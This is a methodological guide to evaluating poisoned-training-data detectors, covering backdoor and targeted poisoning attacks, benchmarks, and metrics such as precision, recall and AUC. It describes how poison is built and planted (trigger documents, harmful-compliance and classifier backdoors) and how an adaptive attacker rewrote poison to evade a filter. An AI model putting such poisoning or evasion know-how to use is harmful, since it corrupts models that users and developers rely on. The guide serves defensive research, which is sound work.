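# How to evaluate detectors of poisoned training data

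## What poison detectors do and what an evaluation has to show

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters training samples to change what the model learns. These samples are called poison samples, and all others count as clean, even if they contain errors or are badly labelled.

Such attacks are possible because developers collect data from sources they don't control, such as web crawls, public datasets and outside contractors. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, lists some early real cases. Microsoft's chatbot Tay picked up offensive statements from the people who talked to it. A group of extremists submitted wrongly labelled pictures to skew Google's image search.

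A poison detector scores or marks training samples as suspected poison. Researchers test one by planting poison, then checking whether the marked samples are the planted ones (identity) and whether the model's bad behaviour depended on them (cause). Identity is much easier to check because it only requires comparing two lists, while cause requires another round of training. Researchers can be badly wrong if they measure only identity and assume cause to avoid the extra training.

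### Three kinds of poisoning

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase that the attacker chose. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted one in language models that they trained from scratch. Each poison document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). A backdoored model writes normally until the trigger appears, and then produces gibberish. Planting the backdoor took 250 documents, whether the model had 600 million or 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, that was 0.00016% of the training tokens.

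Targeted poisoning doesn't always need a trigger. Shadowcast, an attack on models that answer questions about pictures, uses image-text pairs that look plausible individually but together teach the model to treat pictures of one concept as if they showed another. The attacker doesn't need to do anything after training, because an ordinary user can set off the attack with an ordinary picture. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) reproduced Shadowcast and found that it worked in about 97% of test cases.

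Poison can also change a language model's behaviour on topics unrelated to the poisoned data. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned a model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and then asked it 44 questions, most of them unrelated to careers, such as what it would wish for, how to put out burning oil and what religion it would design. A second model judged about 45% of the answers misaligned, meaning roughly that they clashed with human values, against fewer than 5% before the fine-tuning. This was an experiment rather than an attack, and the entire fine-tuning set was bad advice, which is more control than an attacker would normally have. Diluting the bad data can weaken the effect. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, fine-tuned a model on a mixed dataset containing insecure code, and it scored near 1% on a measure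 of "evil" answers. Training on only the most misaligned 10–20% of samples gave scores about ten times higher.

Two measurements describe the result of an attack. Attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the trained model does what the attacker wanted. Clean performance is how well the model does on ordinary tasks that the attack does not target. Souly and colleagues also built a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. Attack success there is the share of triggered texts that switch, and clean performance is the share of untriggered texts that stay in English. Some attacks need a substitute for the success rate. The substitute was the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, for the gibberish backdoor and the rate of misaligned answers for the career advice.

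An evaluation should report clean performance alongside attack success, because a defence can also stop an attack by ruining the model. Li and colleagues tested their own filter and RoCLIP, a defence that works during training, against the MM-Poison attack. Both lowered the attack measure by about 20 points, but clean performance fell by half a point with the filter and by 59 points with RoCLIP.

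### What goes in and what comes out

A detector takes a training set and returns a score for each sample, a ranking of the samples, or a flagged set of samples to remove. TraceGuard, the filter that Li and colleagues built for image-text data, produces all three. It computes six measurements for each image-text pair, such as how often a short phrase in the caption recurs across the corpus and whether similar images have similar captions. It converts the measurements to ranks and combines them into five rankings, then counts how many of the five place each pair in the top 10%. It uses those counts to choose a cutoff, and refines the set above the cutoff by looking for shared phrases or sharp drops in the measurements. The user doesn't need to supply the poison rate, a description of the attack or a trained copy of the model at risk.

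How to test a detector depends on whether it outputs a ranking or a flagged set. A ranking has highest-ranked samples even when the data contains no poison, and someone still has to choose how many to remove. A flagged set already has a cutoff, so testing the set also tests the cutoff, including on data without poison. On poison-free corpora from a single source, TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of the samples, and on a mixture of sources it removed 20%.

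Traceback starts from an observed model failure and looks for the training samples responsible. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) describes the usual case for a classifier, in which someone notices after deployment that the model misclassifies a particular input, and the tool works back from that input to the poison samples behind it. A traceback tool therefore has an example of the damage, which a detector lacks, but its answer covers only that failure. Poison that serves another purpose can stay in the data even when the tool works correctly.

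### Identity and cause

To check whether a detector flagged the right samples, the evaluator compares the flagged set with the true poison set, the full list of poison samples in the training data. The evaluator has this list because they planted the poison. The two main measures are precision, the share of the flagged set that is poison, and recall, the share of the poison that the detector flagged.

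To check whether the flagged samples caused the bad behaviour, the evaluator trains the model again without them. If the behaviour goes away, but remains when another batch of the same size is removed instead, then it depended on the flagged samples.

Training samples can cause harmful behaviour without anyone having planted them. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied OLMo 2, an open language model from AllenAI. One stage of its training used 378,341 preference pairs, each a prompt with one response to favour and one to avoid. An automated pipeline had collected the responses from 20 language models and used another model to grade them, and some pairs favoured a harmful answer over a refusal. The trained model sometimes complied with a dangerous request that it otherwise refused when the request included a harmless instruction, such as a word limit. Xiao and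 Aranguri ranked the pairs by how closely each one's training signal matched this change in behaviour, dropped the top 30,000 and retrained. The rate of harmful responses fell from 7.63% to 2.86%. Dropping 30,000 pairs at random gave 6.67%, and dropping 12,000 at random gave 8.18%, so changes of about a point look like noise, but the fall to 2.86% looks too large to be noise.

Crossing identity with cause gives four cases, and each has a real example.

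| | The behaviour depended on the samples | The behaviour did not depend on them |
|---|---|---|
| **Planted** | Li and colleagues removed every Shadowcast poison sample, and attack success fell from 97.17% to 0.17%. | Souly and colleagues planted 100 trigger documents in place of 250, and the backdoor did not take hold. |
| **Clean** | Xiao and Aranguri removed preference pairs that a grading pipeline had mislabelled, and harmful responses fell by more than half. | Li and colleagues removed random clean samples from the Shadowcast data, and attack success stayed at 98.17%. |

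Li and colleagues trained one model per condition in the Shadowcast tests, so nothing hangs on the one-point difference between 97.17% and 98.17%.

Some benchmarks include poisoned samples that have almost no effect on the model, which can make a detector look more useful than it is. In Li and colleagues' comparison of 19 attack configurations, one attack, CorruptEncoder, succeeded in only 0.02% of cases before any defence was applied. TraceGuard got a perfect score for identifying CorruptEncoder's poisoned samples, finding all of them and removing no clean ones, but there was effectively no attack to stop. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the case as a control.

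Removing a flagged set can also make no difference even when it consists of real, working poison, because the poison that the detector missed is enough. Suppose an attacker plants 500 of the gibberish documents and a detector finds half of them. The remaining 250 are as many as Souly and colleagues needed for a working backdoor, so the removal would probably change little. If the attacker instead plants 250 and the detector finds 150, the remaining 100 would probably be too few. Recall is similar in the two cases, at 50% and 60%, but the outcomes would probably be opposite.

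ToxicTextCLIP, an attack on image-text models, gave a similar result. TraceGuard flagged 91% of the poison. When Li and colleagues removed only those samples, attack success fell from 81.16% to 78.98%. When they also removed the poison that TraceGuard missed, it fell to 1.55%. Each condition again had one training run, but the 77-point gap between the two removals is unlikely to be due to chance.

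How bad a sample looks doesn't reliably predict its effect either. Every example in the career-advice set was harmful, but when Paulo and colleagues removed a random 20% of them, the misalignment rate stayed at about 45%. They then estimated how far each example had pushed the model towards misaligned answers. Removing the 20% with the highest estimates lowered the rate to about 40%, while removing the 20% with the lowest estimates, more than a thousand pieces of bad advice, raised it to almost 55%.

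### Who needs which answer

Someone cleaning a dataset before training has no model failure to investigate and usually doesn't know whether there has been an attack. The most useful figure in a published test is therefore the attack success rate after training on the filtered data, together with clean performance and the share of clean data lost. High recall is encouraging but doesn't guarantee that the attack fails, as ToxicTextCLIP shows. For cleaning, it also matters little whether a harmful sample was malicious or just mislabelled, since the backwards OLMo 2 pairs deserved removal either way. Poison that has no effect yet is harder to judge. A hundred planted documents did nothing in Souly and colleagues' models, but if the attacker gets another 150 into the next crawl, the old ones may count towards the total, so there is some value in finding them.

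An incident investigator first needs to find which samples, if any, produced the failure that users saw. Neither retraining nor a detector's flag can show whether somebody planted those samples, and Li and colleagues warn against reading a removal decision as proof that a data contributor meant harm. An investigator who traced OLMo 2's failure to the responsible pairs, and then looked for who was behind them, would have found an automated grading pipeline rather than an attacker. Evidence of planting has to come from other sources, such as records of who supplied the samples and when.

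Someone comparing methods needs to test both identity and cause on the same attacks, because methods that find about the same share of the poison can differ in how much their filtering reduces attack success. On ToxicTextCLIP, three of the filters that Li and colleagues tested each found between 91% and 94% of the poison. Training on the data left by CLIPScore filtering, which drops pairs whose image and text match poorly, cut attack success by 46 points. Training on the data left by the other two, TraceGuard and VDC, did not cut it at all.

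Paulo and colleagues found a related gap between detecting bad data and changing a model's behavior when they fine-tuned one on an even mix of good and bad advice. WildGuard, an off-the-shelf safety classifier, told the two apart almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad sample scores above a randomly chosen good one.) Influence scores, which estimate each sample's effect on the model, had an AUC of 0.9171. But when they removed data by score and retrained, WildGuard did no better than the influence scores. Paulo and colleagues describe the two methods as equal in one sentence and put the influence scores ahead in the next.

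## Choosing the attacks and fixing the true poison set

An evaluator has to build the test data before running any detector. The unit is an attack instance: one attack method with one target, one set of poison samples and one training set. Changing any of these gives a new instance, and a detector that copes with one can fail on the next. The steps go in this order:

1. Choose the attack method, the target, the number of poison samples and the training set.
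2. Plant the poison. Give every training sample an ID, and keep a separate list of which IDs are poison, which attack each belongs to and, if the attacker altered an existing sample, what the original was.
3. Shuffle the data, so that a detector can't pick out the poison by its position in the file.
4. Train one model on the poisoned data and another on a clean version of the same data, with no defence in either case.
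5. Check that the attack works on the first model and not on the second.

### How much the conditions matter

Early papers on poisoning image classifiers each chose their own conditions, which made their results hard to compare. In *Just How Toxic Is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues recreated four published attacks in roughly their original settings and then ran them under common ones. They used seeded random draws to pick the target and the images to alter, so these were the same for every attack. No pixel could change by more than 8 of its 255 brightness levels.

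They trained the models in two ways. In transfer learning, they froze a network pretrained on other images and trained only a final layer on the poisoned data. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, this data had 25 poison samples among 2,500 images. They also trained whole networks from scratch, with 500 poison samples in the full CIFAR-10 training set. Each test had 100 trials, except for training from scratch on TinyImageNet, a larger collection, which had 25.

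| Attack | Original settings | CIFAR-10, transfer | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 92% | 22% | 1.3% | 49% |
| Convex Polytope | 88% | 33% | 0.7% | 14% |
| Clean Label Backdoor | 86% | 5% | 1.0% | 3% |
| Hidden Trigger Backdoor | 69% | 10% | 2.7% | 3% |

The transfer columns show results for an attacker who has the exact network the victim will use. When the attacker prepared the poison on a different network, no attack got above 11%.

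The ranking of the attacks changed along with their success rates. Feature Collision and Convex Polytope performed about equally in their original settings. Under the same conditions, Convex Polytope was somewhat ahead on CIFAR-10 and far behind on TinyImageNet. Bullseye Polytope, a newer attack, succeeded 85% of the time in transfer learning on CIFAR-10 but only 2.3% of the time when the model was trained from scratch. Witches' Brew, also newer, succeeded 26% of the time against models trained from scratch.

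A single change to the setup can break an attack. Feature Collision's success rate fell from 92% to 4% when Schwarzschild and colleagues replaced the original network with ResNet-18, which is more widely used, and to 7% when they instead mirrored the target picture. The original Feature Collision experiments mostly altered pictures of frogs to get an aeroplane misclassified, and success depended heavily on the choice of classes. Drawing targets at random keeps a test from relying on one pair of classes that happens to favour the attack.

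An evaluator should report the number of poison samples as well as the percentage. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoned share at 1% and changed the size of the dataset, attack success varied with no consistent trend. The number is especially important because Souly and colleagues found that a fixed number of documents could backdoor language models of very different sizes.

The poisoning rate also affects how well a detector works, so results at one rate may not hold at another. Li and colleagues tested their TraceGuard filter against one attack, BadCLIP++, at several rates. The filter missed the poison at all four nonzero rates they tried below 5%, but at 20%, filtering cut attack success to 4%.

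### Confirming that the attack works

If an attack succeeds in 0% of cases before any defence, it will also succeed in about 0% after the evaluator removes the flagged set, a random set, or nothing. A removal experiment on this attack therefore can't distinguish a good detector from a useless one. CorruptEncoder has this problem because it almost never worked.

Weak attacks are nearly as bad. *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) tested nine defences against seven image backdoors. One backdoor, a faint pattern of stripes, worked in 18.9% of cases on CIFAR-10 with no defence. It worked more often with seven of the nine defences, in up to 45.3% of cases. Some of the defences may have helped the attacker, but a weak attack whose success rate varies a lot between training runs could produce the same numbers.

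An attack with a high success rate in a published paper may fail when the evaluator trains the model differently. In *PoisonForge* (2026), Sun, Suri and colleagues fine-tuned three language models on poisoned data in two ways. Attack success averaged 43.1% with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and 4.7% when they updated all the weights. An evaluator who took the poison from the LoRA experiment but updated all the weights would mostly be testing detectors on an attack that doesn't work.

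A proper check of a backdoor includes inputs with the trigger, inputs without it and inputs with an irrelevant phrase in its place, on both the poisoned model and the clean one. Success on triggered inputs alone doesn't show how much the behavior depends on the trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models. One of their attacks makes a model comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. In the strongest version for Gemma-3-12B, the model complied 79% of the time with the trigger and 45% without it, so only 34 percentage points depended on the trigger. Another attack makes a safety classifier label harmful prompts as safe. In one Qwen3-4B model with this backdoor, 97% of randomly chosen tokens also flipped the label. That model was badly damaged, but its trigger had little more effect than most other tokens.

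The evaluator should set a minimum attack success rate before running the detector. Otherwise they may be tempted to drop the attacks on which a favoured detector does badly. Attacks below the minimum can stay in the comparison with the true poison set, but as a separate group, because weak poison can also be harder to find. When Li and colleagues weakened five attacks while keeping the share of poison the same, the measurements that TraceGuard relies on moved closer to those of clean data.

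They also let an attacker who knew how TraceGuard works rewrite the BadCLIP++ poison. Changing both the images and the text cut TraceGuard's recall to 1%, but it also cut the attack's success rate without any defence from 87.4% to 8.07%, so most of the poison TraceGuard missed had little effect. A different backdoor remained more effective. Two alternative phrasings cut recall to 12.67% and raised the success rate after filtering from 1.55% to 16.49%.

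### Deciding which samples count as poison

Most samples are clearly either poison or clean, but the evaluator should decide how to label the unclear ones, and record those decisions, before seeing any detector's output.

Deleting the poison restores the original dataset if the attacker added new samples, but loses some of the original data if the attacker altered existing ones. For the stripe attack on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign pictures, Alex and colleagues put the pattern on at least 300 images from a class of at least 1,000. In a class of exactly 1,000, removing the poison would delete at least 30% of the images, which alone might make the model worse at recognizing that sign. The clean comparison model should train on data with the original images restored, so that the evaluator can distinguish the effect of losing those images from the damage done by the poison.

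Some attacks include helpers, which are training samples that look harmless but support the attack. Hughes and colleagues trained models on harmful requests with the trigger, paired with harmful answers, and on the same requests without the trigger, paired with refusals. The refusals teach the model to misbehave only when the trigger appears. If an attacker supplied them, they would count as poison by definition, but each one is a good training sample, and it would be odd to penalize a detector for keeping it. The simplest solution is to label helpers separately and report recall with and without them.

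Evaluators also have to decide how to label copies and near-duplicates of poison samples. An exact copy is poison no matter who made it, because it has the same effect on training. A clean sample that happens to resemble the poison should still be labeled clean. Partial copies, such as a web page that quotes part of a poison document, need a rule. For example, a partial copy could count as poison if it contains both the trigger and the attacker's intended response.

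Deduplication can also change what counts as a sample. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests three anomaly detectors on instructions alone, responses alone and instruction-response pairs, removing duplicates separately for each. If 50 poison samples share an instruction, deduplicating the instructions merges them into one item. If a clean sample has the same instruction, that item is both poison and clean. Evaluators can avoid this by mapping every flagged item back to the original training samples before they count anything.

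A planted sample should keep its poison label even if it has no effect. An attack that fails in one training run may succeed in another, and the true poison set shouldn't change with the training seed. The evaluator can instead record that the attack instance failed.

Labels are least useful when every sample may push the model slightly in the same direction. Paulo and colleagues' career-advice data was all bad advice, so any flagged set, even a random one, would have perfect precision. Evaluators can mix in clean samples of the same type, as Paulo and colleagues did in their even mix of good and bad advice. Or they can skip the labels and measure how much the behaviour changes when they remove different subsets of the same size.

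### Benchmarks for language models

Several recent benchmarks offer ready-made attacks on language models, but most measure how vulnerable models are or how well a defender can examine a finished model, so they need some adapting before they can test a detector of poisoned data.

PoisonForge makes a fine-tuned model insert a chosen item, such as a country or a year, into its answers for one type of task, such as writing a poem from a title. The attack uses no trigger, and the model should behave normally on other tasks. Sun and colleagues mixed 10 poison samples with 1,000 clean ones and fine-tuned 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They varied the type of item, whether it was one fixed word or anything from a category, how often it appeared in each poison sample, and how long the answers were.

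An evaluator can't assume that a configuration works just because it comes from the benchmark. Across the main poem-writing tests, attack success averaged 38.8%, and 11 of the 12 models went above 70% in their most vulnerable configuration, but some configurations barely worked. With five mentions per poison sample, models learned to insert a year in 77.9% of cases but a famous person's name in only 12.7%. The choice of poison samples also mattered. One configuration on Gemma-2-9B averaged 63.7% over three random draws of the data, with a standard deviation of 16.2 points.

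PoisonForge also has two features that could inflate a detector's score. The clean samples come from 20 other tasks, so when the target task is poem-writing, every poem-writing sample in the training set is poison. GPT-4o wrote the poisoned answers, while the clean ones come from an existing collection. A detector could therefore find all the poison by flagging poems, or GPT-4o's style, without noticing the planted word. This doesn't matter much for measuring attack success, which is what Sun and colleagues built the benchmark for (they leave testing defences to future work). To test a detector, an evaluator should add clean poems by GPT-4o and then measure attack success again, because those poems may weaken the attack.

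ToxScreen is better on this point in at least one of its attacks, which makes a model speak badly of a particular person, because Claude wrote both the poisoned and the clean examples. Hughes and colleagues also trained a matched clean model for every configuration and used poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. They tested whether a defender can recover the trigger from a finished model without seeing the training data, so the published scores don't measure how well data detectors work. Attack success also varies between models. The strongest version of the attack that makes answers negative in tone succeeded 85% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 5% on OLMo-3-7B.

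Two older benchmarks cover other cases. *PoisonBench* (2024) uses preference data, where each sample is a pair of responses, and varies the model size, poison concentration and trigger. *BackdoorLLM* (2024) provides a standard pipeline for backdoor attacks on language models. Some of BackdoorLLM's attacks edit a model's weights or steer its internal states, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). Those attacks leave no poison samples, so they don't belong in a test of data detectors.

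### Several attacks in one training set

Most tests plant one attack at a time, but a web crawl could easily contain poison from several attackers. Alex and colleagues put up to seven backdoors into the same image dataset, with at most one trigger per image, and clean accuracy fell by less than a percentage point.

The attacks affected one another. On GTSRB, a backdoor triggered by a single pixel worked in 1% of cases when it was the only attack and in 93% of cases alongside the others. On CIFAR-10, the same backdoor's success rate fell from 67% alone to 35% with the others. Step 5 therefore has to use the combined training set, because an attack's success rate there may be very different from its rate alone.

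A detector's performance can change just as sharply when several attacks are present at once. Spectral Signatures, a defence that removes the 15% of images with the most unusual internal representations, cut the success rate of one blended-pattern backdoor on CIFAR-10 to 1.9% when it was the only attack. With all seven attacks present, the same backdoor worked 99.8% of the time after filtering. The fixed removal budget might be part of the reason, since there was more poison to find, but Alex and colleagues also point out that the method assumes a simpler pattern than several attacks on one class produce.

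When the data contains several attacks, the evaluator needs separate results for each one. The CIFAR-10 attacks ranged from 25 to 1,500 poison images, and together they made up about 8% of the dataset, or roughly 4,000 images. A detector could miss all 25 images of the smallest attack, which worked almost every time in the combined dataset, and still have an overall recall above 99%.

### Keeping tuning and test attacks apart

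Developers need some attacks on which to choose a detector's settings, such as how many samples to remove. If they report results on the same attacks, they will probably overstate how well it detects others. The evaluator should choose every setting on one group of attacks, then freeze the detector and test it on another group.

The test group should contain attack methods, targets and training sets that the developers didn't use for tuning, not just poison generated with a new random seed. Copies and close variants of a poison sample should all stay in the same group. Alex and colleagues did part of this by tuning all the defences on CIFAR-10 and running them unchanged on GTSRB and Imagenette, a small set of photographs. Their own defence, BaDLoss, removes the 40% of samples whose errors change in the most unusual way during training. With BaDLoss, attacks still worked 8% of the time on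 average on CIFAR-10, 10% on GTSRB and 19% on Imagenette. This is good evidence that the settings carry over to new data, but weaker evidence about new attacks, because the backdoors on the other two datasets were of the same types as those on CIFAR-10.

Li and colleagues used the same TraceGuard settings for all 19 attack configurations and used the poison labels only for scoring. This rules out adjusting the filter for each attack, but the developers could still have chosen the settings after seeing results on the same 19. A reader would therefore also want to know which attacks they looked at while choosing them.

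Sun and colleagues saw the difference between easy and hard test groups when they trained a program to predict whether an attack would have high, medium or low success. It was right 71.2% of the time on models it hadn't seen, but only 47.9% and 37.8% on two new tasks. When they added the length of the task's input as a predictor and trained on all but one task at a time, the figures rose to 74.7% and 82.6%. But they had added input length because of the poor results on those two tasks, so the tasks were no longer a completely fresh test.

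The same problem arises with detectors that turn out to work backwards. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a filter that treats samples with high loss, meaning those the model predicts badly, as suspicious. On two of three datasets its AUC was 0.000, so every poison sample looked less suspicious than every clean one. Reversing the score would make the filter perfect on those datasets, but nobody would have known to do so without the labels. The reversed filter therefore has to be tested on new attacks before anyone can say how good it is.

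The test group should also include poison-free datasets. The clean versions from step 4 can be used first, but a poison-free mixture of sources is a harder test, as TraceGuard's needless removals showed. *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems* (2025) tested language models only on poisoned sensor readings, so a model that labelled everything poisoned would have scored perfectly. The paper acknowledges that the experiment doesn't cover false positives.

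Even a test that includes clean samples can have too few of them. BenchDoor compares the poison with an equal number of clean samples. That ratio doesn't affect AUC, but it would make precision look far better than it would be in a real corpus where poison is rare.

### Data that someone else contaminated

Naturally contaminated data has no true poison set, because nobody kept a complete list of the bad examples. Sometimes the evaluator knows where part of the bad data came from. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) covers Poison Fountain, a project that supplies corrupted text to AI companies' web crawlers. A quality classifier for web data rated 42.6% of this text good enough to keep, against 11.2% of ordinary English pages from a raw crawl. Knowing the text's source doesn't show that it would harm a model, so the researchers also ran the filters on three published sets of poison with demonstrated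 effects, each paired with a clean counterpart. The share of text that survived filtering never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points between poison and its clean counterpart.

When even the source is unknown, recall can't be measured because nobody can count the poison a detector missed. People can inspect the flagged samples to estimate how many are bad, though they may miss subtle poison. Removal experiments are still possible, as in the OLMo 2 case, because they need an observed behaviour but not labels.

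An evaluator can also plant known poison in the contaminated data and measure recall on the planted part. The result applies to that type of poison, and the detector may do better or worse on the poison that was already there. Flagged samples from outside the planted set shouldn't automatically count as false positives, because some may be unnoticed contamination.

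## Comparing the flagged set with the true poison set

An evaluator who has the true poison set can score a detector by counting four kinds of outcome. A true positive (TP) is a poison sample that the detector flags, and a false negative (FN) is one that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a clean sample that the detector flags, and a true negative (TN) is one that it does not flag.

Suppose a training set has 50,000 samples, 500 of them poisoned, and a detector flags 98.4% of the poisoned samples and 5.4% of the clean ones. The two rates are TraceGuard's averages across the 19 attack configurations that Li and colleagues tested.

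| | Poison | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 492 (TP) | 2,673 (FP) | 3,165 |
| **Not flagged** | 8 (FN) | 46,827 (TN) | 46,835 |
| **Total** | 500 | 49,500 | 50,000 |

From rates like these, a reader might expect most of the flagged set to be poison. In fact, about 84% of it is clean. Four common measures come straight from the counts:

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
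| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 492 / 3,165 = 15.5% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 492 / 500 = 98.4% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 2,673 / 49,500 = 5.4% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 984 / 3,665 = 26.8% |

Precision doesn't measure how much poison the detector missed. If a dataset contains 500 poison samples and a detector flags only one sample, correctly, its precision is 100%, but the other 499 poison samples remain in the data.

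Recall doesn't account for clean samples flagged by mistake, so flagging the entire training set gives a recall of 100%. It is also a proportion, so it doesn't show how many poison samples remain. A detector with 98.4% recall misses 8 of 500 poison samples, but 320 of 20,000, which is more than the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor. An evaluator should therefore report the number of missed samples alongside recall.

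A low false positive rate can still mean losing many clean samples. Here, 5.4% is 2,673 clean samples, more than five for every poison sample in the data. The rate also gives every clean sample equal weight, though losing the only examples of a rare topic may do more harm than losing the same number of near-duplicates.

Accuracy, the share of all samples that the detector classifies correctly, is close to useless when poison is rare. The example detector has an accuracy of 94.6%, but a detector that never flags anything has 99%.

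### How the amount of poison changes precision

Recall uses only the poison samples and the false positive rate uses only the clean ones. Precision uses both, so it depends on how much of the training set is poison. If p is that share:

precision = (recall × p) / (recall × p + false positive rate × (1 − p))

On a dataset of a million samples, 250 of them poisoned, the same detector would flag 246 poisoned samples and about 53,990 clean ones. Precision would fall to about 0.45%, or one poisoned sample in every 220 flagged. Checking each flagged sample for a minute would take about 53 hours for the first dataset and 900 hours for the second. To reach 50% precision on the second dataset at the same recall, the detector would have to flag only about one in 4,000 clean samples.

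Li and colleagues' results show how precision can vary with the amount of poison in a corpus, even when a detector performs about equally well. TraceGuard found all the poison from two attacks, BadCLIP++ and Text-Guided Backdoor, and flagged about 5% of the clean samples each time. It removed 5% of the first corpus and 10% of the second, which implies that poison made up about 0.3% of the first and 5% of the second. Precision, the share of removed samples that were poison, was therefore about 6% for the first corpus and 50% for the second.

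If half the samples were poisoned, as in BenchDoor, the example detector would have a precision of 94.8%. An evaluator can use the formula to recalculate precision for a more realistic share of poisoned samples, if recall and the false positive rate stay the same.

They may not stay the same. In the main comparison, where about 0.3% of the data was poisoned, TraceGuard caught every BadCLIP++ poison sample. In a separate test of different poison rates, it removed 10% of the data each time but missed every poison sample at rates below 5%. It is safest to run the detector on data with a realistic amount of poison and use the formula only for small adjustments.

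### F1 and measures of a ranking

F1 combines precision and recall into one number, which is low if either of them is low. It gives the two equal weight, but someone cleaning a dataset may care more about one than the other.

*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector of poisoned samples in the data used to fine-tune language models. For each sample, the detector computes the gradient in the model's final layer, which is the change to the weights that training on the sample would favour, and measures how evenly it spreads over different directions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned samples to score higher because the model has to learn the response to the trigger from them as well as the ordinary task. They tested GradSentry on four question-answering datasets with four backdoor attacks each, usually with 10% of the samples poisoned.

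GradSentry found all the poison in all 16 of these tests, but its F1 on one dataset, WebQA, was only 70% to 73%. Based on the published figures for the attack that inserts a rare word, it flagged all of the roughly 340 poison samples there, along with about 270 clean ones. GraCeFul, an older method that groups similar gradients together, had an F1 of 93.9% on the same data. It flagged no clean samples but missed about 39 poison samples.

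GraCeFul is clearly better by F1. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned on the data that each method left, the attack never succeeded. But 39 poison samples could be enough to keep a backdoor working in other cases, so someone worried about the attack might prefer GradSentry.

F1 also changes with the poison rate, because precision does. GradSentry's recall was 100% at every poison rate from 1% to 90%, but its average F1 was 82.4% at rates of 5% or less and 98.8% at rates above 50%. Comparing F1 across papers makes little sense unless the poison rates were similar.

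If a detector gives every sample a score, the evaluator can also try every cutoff. Plotting recall against the false positive rate at each cutoff gives the ROC curve. The area under this curve is the AUC, in which a tie between a poison sample and a clean one counts as half a correct ranking. A random ranking has an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

Average precision is an alternative that depends more on the top of the ranking. The evaluator goes down the ranking, notes the precision each time they reach a poison sample, and averages those values. Unranked poison samples count as zero. A random ranking has an average precision close to the poison share, which is 1% in the 50,000-sample example.

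Two detectors with the same AUC can behave very differently. Suppose that on the 50,000 samples, detector A ranks 475 of the 500 poisons above everything else and the other 25 at the bottom. Detector B ranks 2,475 clean samples first, then all 500 poisons, then everything else. Both have an AUC of 0.95, but average precision is 0.95 for A and 0.09 for B. If the user can remove only 500 samples, A finds 475 poisons and B finds none.

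Average precision can also mislead. A user who can tolerate losing 6% of the data is better off with B, which finds all 500 poisons in the first 2,975 samples it flags. With A, the last 25 poisons stay in the data until the user has removed almost everything else.

For this reason, it helps to report recall at a fixed false positive rate that a user could accept. Li and colleagues did this for individual measurements on five attacks, at a false positive rate of 5%. Image-text similarity, which is commonly used to filter image-text data, never had a recall above 13%. Phrase frequency in the corpus had a recall of 100% on Text-Guided Backdoor but 2% on Shadowcast. Even a 5% false positive rate would be too high for some uses, since it means removing about 50,000 clean samples from a corpus of a million.

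### What chance looks like

A detector that flags samples at random has a recall about equal to its false positive rate, and a precision about equal to the share of the training set that is poison. So recall means little without the false positive rate for comparison.

In Li and colleagues' comparison of filters, Detect-CLIP flagged 4.80% of the poison from a simple patch backdoor and 4.95% of the clean samples, which is what random flagging would give. Such low recall is already a sign of a problem, but chance performance can be harder to spot when recall is higher. VDC, which uses vision-language models to look for mismatches between pictures and their text, caught 32% of the poison in another attack but also flagged 31% of the clean samples, so it did little better than random flagging.

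A filter can also do worse than chance. CLIPScore filtering flagged 5.18% of the clean samples in the Shadowcast data and none of the poison, which slightly raised the share of poison in the remaining data.

Dividing recall by the false positive rate shows how many times as likely the detector is to flag a poison sample as a clean one. VDC has higher average recall than CLIPScore filtering (46.9% against 36.5%), but it also has a higher average false positive rate (23.0% against 4.6%). The ratio is therefore about 2 for VDC and 8 for CLIPScore filtering. If 1% of the samples were poisoned, these average rates would give a precision of 2.0% for VDC and 7.4% for CLIPScore filtering.

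The ratio shouldn't replace the two rates, because a detector that flags almost nothing can have a very high ratio and still miss nearly all the poison.

### Choosing the cutoff

A detector's results depend on both its scores and its cutoff. Evaluators choose the cutoff in different ways, some of which require more information about the poison than others.

The simplest choice is a fixed removal budget, such as the top 5% of the ranking. This needs no poison labels, but it limits the precision and recall a detector can reach. In the 50,000-sample example, a 5% budget removes 2,500 samples. The dataset contains only 500 poison samples, so precision can't exceed 20%. If 20% of the data were poison, the same budget could catch at most a quarter of the poison. BaDLoss, a defence by Alex and colleagues, always removes 40% of the data, so with 1% poison its precision can't exceed 2.5%.

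Evaluators can also tune the cutoff on known poison from attacks outside the test group. If they tune it on the labels of the test data instead, they get the best result any cutoff could produce, but a real user would have no way of finding that cutoff.

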